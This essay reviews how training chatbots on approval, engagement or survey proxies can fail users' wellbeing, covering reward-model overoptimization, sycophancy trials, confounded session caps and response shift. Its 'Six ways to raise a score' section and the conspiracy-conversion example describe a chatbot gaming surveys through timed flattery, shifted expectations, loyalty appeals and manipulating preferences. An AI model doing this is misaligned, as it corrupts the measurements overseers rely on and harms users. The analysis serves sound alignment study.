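The reassurance curve is the best-of-n formula with α = 2 and β = 1. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a provider that watches only the proxy never sees a peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 drafts per message, and it still fitted when they tried 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

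Larger reward models did better, mainly because β fell smoothly as they grew. Under best-of-n, halving β while holding α fixed doubles the height of the peak and allows four times as much KL before the score starts to fall. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so nearly all of the improvement came from the lower β. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal failure and interpret its decline as growing robustness to unfamiliar replies.

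Two other results are more surprising. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so the bigger chatbot was no quicker to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The comparison covered only these two sizes. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model gave no better gold score at a given KL than stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

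The reinforcement learning formula also predicts how much collecting fresh labels would help. If a provider splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds.

Fresh labels can correct a reward model that mispredicts users' ratings, but the relation between those ratings and users' wellbeing can fail too. If the woman who asks about ambiguous messages sincerely likes her fortieth evening of comfort, she will rate it highly, and a new reward model will predict that rating correctly. Only new data about how her life is going could reveal that her ratings no longer track her wellbeing.

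### What later work changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the true score, and the reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length, the best-known feature that such training exaggerates, did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

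Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one, by asking how far a provider should optimize given the labels it has. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of labeled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a typical prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), extra optimization has nothing left to draw on, so the paper recommends setting the budget at about that level. Ten times as many comparisons then justify only 2.3 more nats. The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and that whole increase is worth 6.2 nats.

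The theory explains why the true score stops rising but not why it falls. The paper's proof that a provider can come close to this limit uses the best possible estimate of the true reward given the labels as its proxy, and choosing replies by such an estimate never makes them worse on average. A real reward model has no such guarantee for replies unlike those it was trained on. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits the peaks almost as well as the square root of a logarithm (explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%), though the square root's advantage is clearer for the larger models.

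All three papers use a language model in place of people, and the 2026 paper lists human preferences and actual chatbot training among the things still to test. The papers are good evidence that reward models fail in this pattern, but they can't show where reassurance, or any other habit, stops being good for someone.

### Warmth in five doses

The closest thing to a dose experiment on people is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user, through simulated emotion, humor, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the person. They did this by training a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they multiplied by a number λ and added to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, positive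 values make it seek a relationship, and negative values make it cold and formal. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, the vector kept working when users asked the chatbot to behave differently.

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census. 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 1,820 finished the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

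| Measure | Difference | Dose with the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | 0.5 |
| How likeable (0–100) | +5.4 | 0.5 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | 0.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | Not reported |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | Not reported |

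People liked the most relationship-seeking chatbot less than the moderate one. This counts against the simplest fear about training on approval, that it will push warmth up without limit. But the moderate dose of relationship-seeking also produced the most attachment, so a provider that maximized liking would stop where users felt the most sadness at parting. Commercial chatbots may be heading there. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, with the trend going up.

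The relation between dose and liking also changed with exposure. Users rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, users grew sadder at parting from the chatbot and felt less understood by it. The researchers compared each person's trends and classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one would lead one more person to show this pattern.

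The behavioral test of attachment gave a less clear result. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest at the moderate dose but was also raised among users of the coldest chatbot, so the positive and negative doses did not differ significantly overall.

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable benefit for wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average difference between the warm and cold chatbots was small. This is evidence that liking and attachment can rise without an improvement in wellbeing, but it doesn't test for a wellbeing curve like the one for reassurance. If wellbeing were highest at λ = 0 and fell equally steeply on either side, the average difference between positive and negative doses would be zero however much harm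 the extremes did. Separate wellbeing results for each dose would test for such a curve. About 400 people received each dose, which is enough to detect a large drop at λ = 1 but probably not a drop of 0.05 standard deviations.

The trial also tested extremes of chatbot style but not extremes of use. Participants talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day, for pay and under supervision. Someone who talks to a warm chatbot for three hours a night is outside the range tested, and so is someone in a crisis.

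### Wrong in one conversation in a thousand

Extreme behavior can be confined to a small share of conversations. In another invented example, the reply that users rate higher is also better for them 70% of the time in ordinary conversations. In one conversation in a thousand, the user is sliding into a delusion, and the higher-rated reply is better for them only 20% of the time. A provider that checks ratings against outcomes across all conversations will find that they agree 69.95% of the time, which is too close to 70% to reveal the problem. Checking fifty conversations from the rare group would reveal it, because ratings and outcomes would agree in only about ten, compared with 25 by chance.

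A limit on average KL gives little protection here, just as it gave little against rare, huge errors. If training raises the chance that the chatbot endorses a delusion from 5% to 95%, the KL is about 2.65 nats within the affected conversations but less than 0.003 averaged over all conversations, because the affected ones are rare. Ordinary thumbs-ups are enough to cause this shift, even without heavy-tailed error.

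Real chatbots have such regions, and there is some evidence that worse conversations get higher ratings in them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. The researchers, most of whom worked on the study at Anthropic or with it, looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's story of persecution over dozens of exchanges. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that the user apparently sent.

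They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. Severe risks to value judgments and to actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. An average over all traffic therefore mostly reflects subjects in which the risk is rare.

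Claude models made these classifications. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. The rates are better read as orders of magnitude than as exact figures.

The approval ratings come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern held within individual topics, so it can't be explained just by people who ask about relationships giving higher ratings. Conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had gone against their own values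 by acting on the chatbot's words or accepting its moral judgments. Sharma and colleagues explain this by noting that the signs they looked for often included regret. If so, approval fell once users had noticed the harm, and users who had adopted false beliefs mostly hadn't noticed it.

This doesn't show that approval rewards harm. People who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also want to defer to a chatbot and be content with the result. But a provider that trained on these thumbs-ups without adjustment would have no reason to expect that training to discourage such conversations.

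Developers usually train chatbots with a preference model (a reward model that has learned from comparisons), so Sharma and colleagues also tested one. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-n to select replies with a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting from more replies did not clearly raise or lower the share that were disempowering. This is better than we would expect from the raw thumbs-ups, perhaps because the model had learned from more than users' momentary satisfaction. But the model is still a poor defense, since one that protected users would have lowered the share.

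The test applied only mild to moderate optimization pressure. Best-of-32 sampling allows a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the original model, and a long reinforcement learning run could reach replies that are rare or absent among those 32. The grader was also noisy. It sometimes scored two replies with identical advice differently because one added that the user knows best. A chatbot could learn to add that sentence without leaving more of the decision to the user.

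A/B tests also report averages, which can hide a reversal in a rare region, and users in such tests preferred the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew. To find such a reversal, a provider has to sample the region on purpose, so it needs to know roughly where to look. Sharma and colleagues found that risk rose with signs of vulnerability, attachment and dependence, so those are sensible places to start, though this sampling will still miss regions that nobody has thought of.

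### Fifteen generations of engagement

A provider can respond to extremal failure by optimizing in small steps and measuring again after each one. Meta has described doing this for the chatbot characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its results show what repeated optimization on live users can achieve, but its target was engagement, which measures usage and not whether users were better off.

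*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 versions of the model, starting from Llama 3.1. Seven were for internal testing, and Meta released the other eight from July 2024 onwards. In each cycle the team collected conversations with the latest version, had trained annotators compare replies, fitted new reward models, and trained the next version with a mixture of imitation, direct training on preferences and reinforcement learning. They compare this to climbing a hill whose shape they can estimate only near where they stand. Each step had to be large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting, by which they mean raising the reward model's score without raising engagement.

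Seven of the eight released versions increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. So a proxy can stay useful over a long series of optimization steps if the developer updates it at each one, much as Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds predicts.

The team took several precautions against overfitting. Before training the preference models, they filtered the comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis so that the models wouldn't learn to reward those features. They used annotators' preferences as the main reward because users' clicks and reactions were noisy. To check a new version, they measured how often it beat its rival according to two preference models. The first, which was also used in reinforcement learning, scores each reply separately. The second compares two replies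 side by side and wasn't used in reinforcement learning. Improvement on only the first would suggest that the new version had learned that model's quirks. The final check was the A/B test on real users.

The second preference model is a weak held-out measure. Both models started from the same Llama weights and were trained on the same body of preference data, so they are likely to share mistakes about unfamiliar replies. The A/B tests are much more independent, and in them one of the eight versions failed to show the gain, even though it had passed the earlier checks. That alone doesn't establish overfitting, because a new version can fall short for other reasons.

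These checks all test whether engagement really went up, so a rise caused by users becoming dependent would pass every one of them. The seven-day window makes this more likely to go unnoticed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the gap in how engaging people found warm and cold chatbots closed by about 0.36 points per session, so after a working week it would still have been over nine of the original eleven points. Because first impressions matter so much for engagement, Meta also made sure that at least 10% of its training sample came from the first turn of a conversation, which is when warmth appeals most.

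The same procedure could work for wellbeing if the provider measured wellbeing at each step. On the reassurance curve, a provider that moves in steps of 0.25 and surveys users after each one would see a gain of 0.0625 between a = 0.75 and a = 1, then an equal loss at a = 1.25, and could return to a = 1. With a standard deviation of 1 between users, it would need about 4,000 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting either change. If it measured engagement instead, and engagement kept rising, every check would pass and it would continue beyond the peak. Waiting two weeks for outcome reports after each of 15 versions would take 30 weeks, compared with about 20 months for Meta's 15 versions.

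## Does changing the proxy change wellbeing? Causal failure

People who spend ten minutes a day with a chatbot may well be happier than people who spend ninety. A provider that noticed this could limit everyone to half an hour a day without improving anyone's wellbeing. Lighter use and wellbeing can be correlated because they share a cause, such as having friends to see in the evening.

### A cap on session length

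Suppose four users' wellbeing, on a ten-point scale, depends only on how many evenings a week they spend with friends. Users who see friends more often have less time for the chatbot. The provider knows how long each user chats and their wellbeing, but not how often they see friends. It limits everyone to 30 minutes of chat a day.

| User | Evenings with friends | Minutes a day, before | Minutes a day, after | Wellbeing, before | Wellbeing, after |
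|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 90 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 45 | 22.5 | 6 | 6 |

Before the cap, the best-fit line through the four users' data falls by 0.049 wellbeing points per extra minute of use. The provider would therefore expect the average cut of 22.5 minutes to add about 1.1 points, but it adds nothing. After the cap, C and D are as unhappy as before but use the chatbot only ten minutes more than B, so the line is nearly four times as steep. A provider that refitted its model to the new data would wrongly conclude that it needed a tighter cap.

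A real cap might do more than this one. C and D might use the free time to ring a friend, or D might lose the only company he has. The data from before the cap would look the same either way, so the provider can't use them to work out which to expect. They are still useful for prediction, since someone who chats for ninety minutes a day is more likely to be struggling.

Getting people to see more of their friends would both shorten chatbot sessions and raise wellbeing, which makes it an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's shared-cause case. The cap on session length changes only the minutes people spend chatting, so by their definitions it is metric manipulation, even though the provider meant well.

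### A year with chatbot companions

The best long-term data on heavy chatbot use have the same weakness as the provider's logs. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they treated them as companions and how much they confided in them. The wellbeing questions covered life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support.

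People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and heavier use a year later was associated with lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two associations gives an indirect effect of −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for both companionship and confiding. If these were causal, someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through later use. The remaining direct associations between initial use and later wellbeing were −0.03 to −0.04, and none was statistically significant.

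Zhang and colleagues suspect that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with each other. Heavier users reported less time with people in person, and people who spent less time this way reported lower wellbeing. The indirect association through in-person contact was also −0.02 on each of the three measures. The remaining direct associations were −0.05 to −0.06, more than twice as large, although again not significant. In-person contact therefore accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the total association, whereas the paper's abstract says it mainly explains the link between chatbot use and wellbeing.

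The researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start, so the result isn't simply that unhappy people were heavier users to begin with. But they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, together with wellbeing. If a user's closest friend moved away between the surveys, the user would see fewer people, chat more in the evenings and feel worse. His answers would fit the theory even if the chatbot had done him no harm. Low mood could also have come first and led users to avoid people and chat more.

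Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Only 37% of the original participants returned, largely because most had left the recruitment platform and the researchers couldn't contact them. Heavier users and happier users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for this, but acknowledge that it can't remove bias from differences they didn't measure.

The effect through in-person contact, if real, is small. An experiment would need about 39,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, by the same calculation as for comparing chatbot versions.

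### What researchers assigned and what users chose

In a randomized trial, someone whose friend has moved away is as likely to land in one group as in another, so the move doesn't bias the comparison on average. This holds only for what the researchers assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chatbot and conversation. The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Participants largely decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot.

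The randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this is a correlation, as in the Character.AI surveys, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial didn't test whether having one was better or worse than going without.

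An earlier version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported effects of the conditions after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot each day. But daily use differed between conditions, and adjusting for it can undo the randomization. Suppose an engaging voice keeps moderately lonely people talking for an hour a day, while text keeps only very lonely people that long. Among people who chat for an hour, the voice users will be less lonely, so the voice will seem to have helped even if it had no effect on anyone's loneliness. The revised abstract no longer reports the adjusted effects.

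Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no significant effect of chatbot use on people's social health or relationships over 21 days. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the study did not assign them to see it that way.

The observational studies link heavy use to lower wellbeing, but the randomized studies find no average effect of the voice or conversation topic they assigned. These results don't settle whether heavy use is harmful. Three or four weeks may be too short for harm to appear, and assigning a voice or topic doesn't test the effect of an extra hour of use a day. Researchers would have to randomly assign a session cap to find out what it would do.

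### Advice that people follow

A provider might count how often users follow its chatbot's advice. This seems a better proxy for wellbeing than a thumbs-up, because advice is unlikely to help someone who ignores it. The proxy assumes that the advice leads users to act and that acting improves their lives. If acting doesn't improve their lives, the provider can get users to follow advice more often without making them better off.

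Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested most of this chain in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. They had 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups. Eight discussed their health, career or relationships, and the ninth, a control group, discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later, so dropout is a much smaller concern than in the Character.AI study.

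| | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Wellbeing right after the chat, relative to hobbies | −0.09 | 0 |
| Wellbeing after two to three weeks, relative to hobbies | −0.02 (not clearly different from zero) | 0 |

The chatbot gave the hobby group advice anyway, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, so they had some to follow. A provider that compared the two kinds of conversation by how much advice people followed would rate personal advice well above hobbies, even though the groups did not differ in wellbeing.

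Within each group, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 on the study's wellbeing score for personal advice and 0.17 for hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of the advice, because someone who is ready to change their life may both follow suggestions and start to feel better. The session cap example has the same problem, with friends as the confounder instead of readiness to change.

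The trial is good evidence that one personal conversation does people little more good than one about hobbies, but weak evidence about what following the advice did for those who followed it. It doesn't show that following advice is useless, though the paper's title might suggest so. Assignment to personal advice raised the share of people who followed advice by 16 percentage points. If following it really raised each follower's wellbeing by 0.11, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.02, which is within the 95% interval for the difference (−0.07 to 0.04).

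Training on whether people follow advice could also teach the chatbot to flatter. An overall measure of sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed the advice, but in a later exploratory analysis, people followed it more often in conversations with more flattery. This may reflect differences in who was talking to the chatbot rather than an effect of the flattery.

### Agreement that people like

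In the quarrel between the sisters, the chatbot's agreement raised the rating and made a reconciliation less likely. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested for both effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in these live conversations, mostly on seven-point scales.

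| Outcome | Effect of a sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.61 |

Because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, the agreement itself must have raised the ratings, which are the proxy, and weakened the intentions, which are close to the goal. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had seen criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen agreement.

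The experiments also tested a warm, humanlike style, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A provider that made its replies colder because the warmest ones were often the most sycophantic would be correcting the wrong trait.

Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions immediately after one exchange, which is only indirect evidence about wellbeing. Wanting to apologize isn't always good for the person who apologizes, and in the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

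### Changing the survey

Besides style, the study varied who participants thought had written the reply. They all read the same machine-written text, but some believed that it came from a person. This belief raised their rating of its quality by about 0.6 points and their likelihood of returning by about 0.7, so a provider could get the same increases by changing a label. The belief had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

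Similarly, changing when a survey is given can change which behavior scores best, as well as raising everyone's scores. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had talked about hobbies felt better right afterwards than people who had talked about their problems, but the difference had gone by the second survey. Suppose a provider surveys users after two weeks and finds that both kinds of conversation score equally well. To get more answers, it moves the survey to the end of the chat. Talk about hobbies now scores higher, and if the provider trains on the new answers, the chatbot will learn to steer people away from talking about their problems.

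The wording of a question also affects how large the benefit looks. At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about a point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The two groups were much closer on the general wellbeing score, which combines ten questionnaires. The scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but anyone who ignored the advice almost has to give a low answer to that question. A provider that replaced the questionnaires with this one question could report a large benefit without changing its chatbot.

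A change in score caused by a new survey is the easiest causal failure to check for. When a provider wants to change its survey, it can randomly give half of the users of one chatbot version the old survey and the other half the new one. Any consistent difference between the halves comes from the survey. The provider can then avoid comparing this year's answers to the new question with last year's answers to the old one.

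### Small steps don't help

Limiting how hard the chatbot is optimized does little to prevent these mistakes. The session cap doesn't change any replies, so the chatbot's KL divergence from its original version is zero. The first increases in reassurance did help users, but the first minute the cap cuts helps them no more than the thirtieth. The effects also don't need time to build up, since Cheng and colleagues saw them after one conversation.

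More data of the same kind doesn't reveal the mistake either. With four users, the provider's slope of −0.049 is imprecise. A hundred million users like them would make it extremely precise, but it would still describe how users differ from each other, not what happens to a user whose session the provider cuts short.

If the provider asked users about their friends, it would find that those with equally full evenings were equally happy, however many minutes they spent with the chatbot. But it would have to think of asking about friends, and about illness, night shifts and anything else that affects both minutes and happiness. Capping the minutes of a random half of a few hundred users would be better. An outage that happened to cut off only some regions could be nearly as informative, if someone asked users how they were.

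An ordinary A/B test of the cap would also be randomized, but if the provider recorded only usage, it would learn only that sessions got shorter.

### When the proxy needn't be a cause

One reply is that a proxy can be worth training on even if it doesn't cause wellbeing. A doctor can judge whether an antibiotic is working by the patient's temperature, even though cooling the thermometer wouldn't cure the patient. The temperature falls because the infection is clearing up, which also relieves the other symptoms. Similarly, training a chatbot to reduce regret might teach it to help people prepare for difficult conversations. Their relationships would improve, and they would report both less regret and better lives.

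I think this reply is correct, but it needs evidence about how training changes the proxy. Suppose the provider estimates from surveys that a chatbot which lowers regret by half a standard deviation should raise wellbeing by 0.2. It trains two versions that both lower regret by that much. One does it by preparing people for difficult conversations, and the other by telling them that regret is a waste of energy. Wellbeing rises by 0.2 with the first and not at all with the second, even though their regret scores are the same.

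The provider could distinguish them by randomly assigning users to one of the two or to the old chatbot, then comparing the groups on a held-out measure of wellbeing. About 390 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2. If several versions raise the proxy in different ways and wellbeing rises in proportion each time, the proxy is probably a good guide to such changes. The provider can also remove a habit it suspects is a shortcut, such as the remarks about wasted energy, and test again. If the regret scores get worse but wellbeing doesn't change, the habit was improving only the scores.

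In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a proxy and wellbeing rose together. Giving randomly chosen chatbots the user's personal details raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05. Following the advice can hardly explain the gain in wellbeing. Only about four more people in a hundred followed it, so each of them would have had to gain about 1.2 to raise the average by 0.05. That is more than ten times the difference in wellbeing between people who followed the advice and everyone else. The details probably helped in some other way, and Luettgau and colleagues think the details made discussing personal problems less uncomfortable. Even the personalized advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies.

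If this small effect is real, a provider that chose the personalized chatbot because more people followed its advice would have made the better choice. Using the same proxy to choose between personal advice and hobbies would have raised advice-following by 16 percentage points without improving wellbeing.

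## Can the chatbot act on the measurement itself? Adversarial failure

A wellbeing survey is easier to distort than a cholesterol test, which gives the same result whether or not the patient likes the doctor. The person filling in the survey may have spent the past fortnight talking to the chatbot under evaluation. Any effect the chatbot has on their mood, expectations or loyalties can change their answers, even if it does nothing to improve their life.

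A provider knows when it has changed its own survey, but if training has taught a chatbot to influence the answers, the provider may see only that the scores have improved.

### Six ways to raise a score

These examples are hypothetical.

| What the chatbot influences | Example |
|---|---|
| Mood just before the question | It pays the user a compliment in the last message before the survey |
| Expectations | It tells a lonely man that most adults have no close friends, so he becomes content with having none |
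| Understanding of the scale | It talks so much about disasters that a user rates an ordinary bad month 5 instead of 3 |
| Loyalty | It mentions that good results help it stay available, and a fond user gives top marks |
| Who answers | It reminds cheerful users about the survey and says nothing about it to unhappy ones |
| What a judge model rewards | It ends every reply by suggesting a call to a friend, even when the user's friend has just died |

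Training can produce such a habit without any intention on the chatbot's part, but only if three conditions hold. The chatbot's words must be able to raise the score by some means other than improving wellbeing. The chatbot must use such words at least occasionally before training. Training must then reinforce those words because of the higher score. Compliments before a survey at the end of the chat can easily meet all three conditions. If the survey instead arrives on a random day that the chatbot can't predict, it can't time its compliments. If the provider reads the answers but doesn't train on them or use them to choose between versions, nothing reinforces the compliments.

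### When the same answer means something else

Psychologists call a change in how people understand or use a scale "response shift". Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it more formally as an effect that occurs whenever a change in the target, such as quality of life, doesn't fully explain the change in the score. The term goes back to 1979 work by Howard and colleagues on a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the program was beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' standard for dogmatism had changed.

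Later researchers distinguished three kinds of change. In recalibration, the numbers change meaning. A man who rates his back pain 5 out of 10 might rate the same pain 3 after suffering renal colic, which is much worse. In reprioritization, some parts of life start to matter more. Friendships, for example, may matter more to someone after a car crash leaves them with a permanent disability. In reconceptualization, the concept itself changes. Someone who thought of exhaustion as physical may come to see it as part of mental health after a depression.

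A chatbot could plausibly cause any of these changes. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies of health, links recalibration to, among other things, comparisons with people in poorer health. A chatbot can prompt such a comparison in one sentence. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* notes that teaching patients about their condition (psychoeducation) can affect how they answer questions about their symptoms, and chatbots also explain symptoms to people.

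The shift can also make a helpful chatbot look harmful, as with the dogmatism program. A woman who realizes how unhappy her marriage makes her might rate her life lower even though it hasn't changed. Training on her answers would discourage the conversations that helped her realize this.

Howard and colleagues proposed a check called the then-test, in which people rate their earlier state again after the second survey. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decided the 8 should have been a 6, which reduced his improvement from three points to one.

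A provider could ask its users to do the same, but the chatbot could influence those answers too. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people reconstruct the past from their present state and their beliefs about whether they have changed. If people expect a skill to have improved and it hasn't, they may remember having been worse at it than they were. A chatbot that convinced users it had helped them could therefore lead them to remember feeling worse than they did, which would increase the then-test gain.

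### The earlier self and the later self

Some changes in standards are good for people. Someone who stops measuring herself against her sister's career, for example, may well be better off. The provider has to choose whose judgement counts before it can decide whether the chatbot helped her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this choice. A person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given moment form a state, θ, which determines how the person evaluates an AI system's actions. Those actions can also change θ.

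In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first dislikes them and would value the first exposure at −100. That exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations at each moment, it does better by converting him whenever it can expose him at least three times. Before the conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but afterwards he would want it always to show them.

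We can't tell from the numbers alone who is right. The mathematics would be the same if the example were about choir practice instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob dreaded the first rehearsal but came to love singing. In that case, many people would side with the later Bob.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
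|---|---|
| The person at each moment, for that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end, for the whole period | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start, for the whole period | Can lock people into old preferences |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on improving people's preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
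| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their preferences to develop as they would have anyway | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person at each moment, ignoring later effects | Can still reward quick manipulation, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every possible version, each of which must prefer the system to doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

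An outcome report comes closest to letting the user's later self judge, because the user answers after two weeks of the chatbot's influence. A provider could instead record the user's goals at the start and measure progress towards them, which would let the earlier self judge. Carroll and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of Derek, who badly wants to become a poet but will hate it once he is one. A system that judges success by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

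Anderson and colleagues want providers to look further ahead, which discourages some kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts attention now but erodes trust, so a system that counts later visits may learn to avoid it. But a longer horizon also makes room for influence that takes many steps, and gives the system more time to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person's preferences can change once, irreversibly. They prove that if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, the policy that earns the most reward over a long enough horizon always changes them.

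Sharma and colleagues look at how someone came to a judgement, rather than when they made it. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that a chatbot that substitutes its own judgements for theirs risks disempowering them, even if it is meant to help. This counts against the conversion of Bob if the system did it without his knowledge, but not necessarily against choir practice that he agreed to try. However, their argument doesn't give a provider a number to train on.

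### A lasting 0.3 against a momentary 0.8

Training could still favor the wrong habit even if everyone agreed on whose judgement counts. Suppose a chatbot has time either to help a user prepare for a difficult conversation with her mother or to cheer her up just before she answers a wellbeing survey. Helping her prepare raises her wellbeing by a lasting 0.3 points and her survey answer by the same amount. Cheering her up raises her answer by 0.8 points, but the effect wears off by morning. Training on the survey therefore favors cheering her up.

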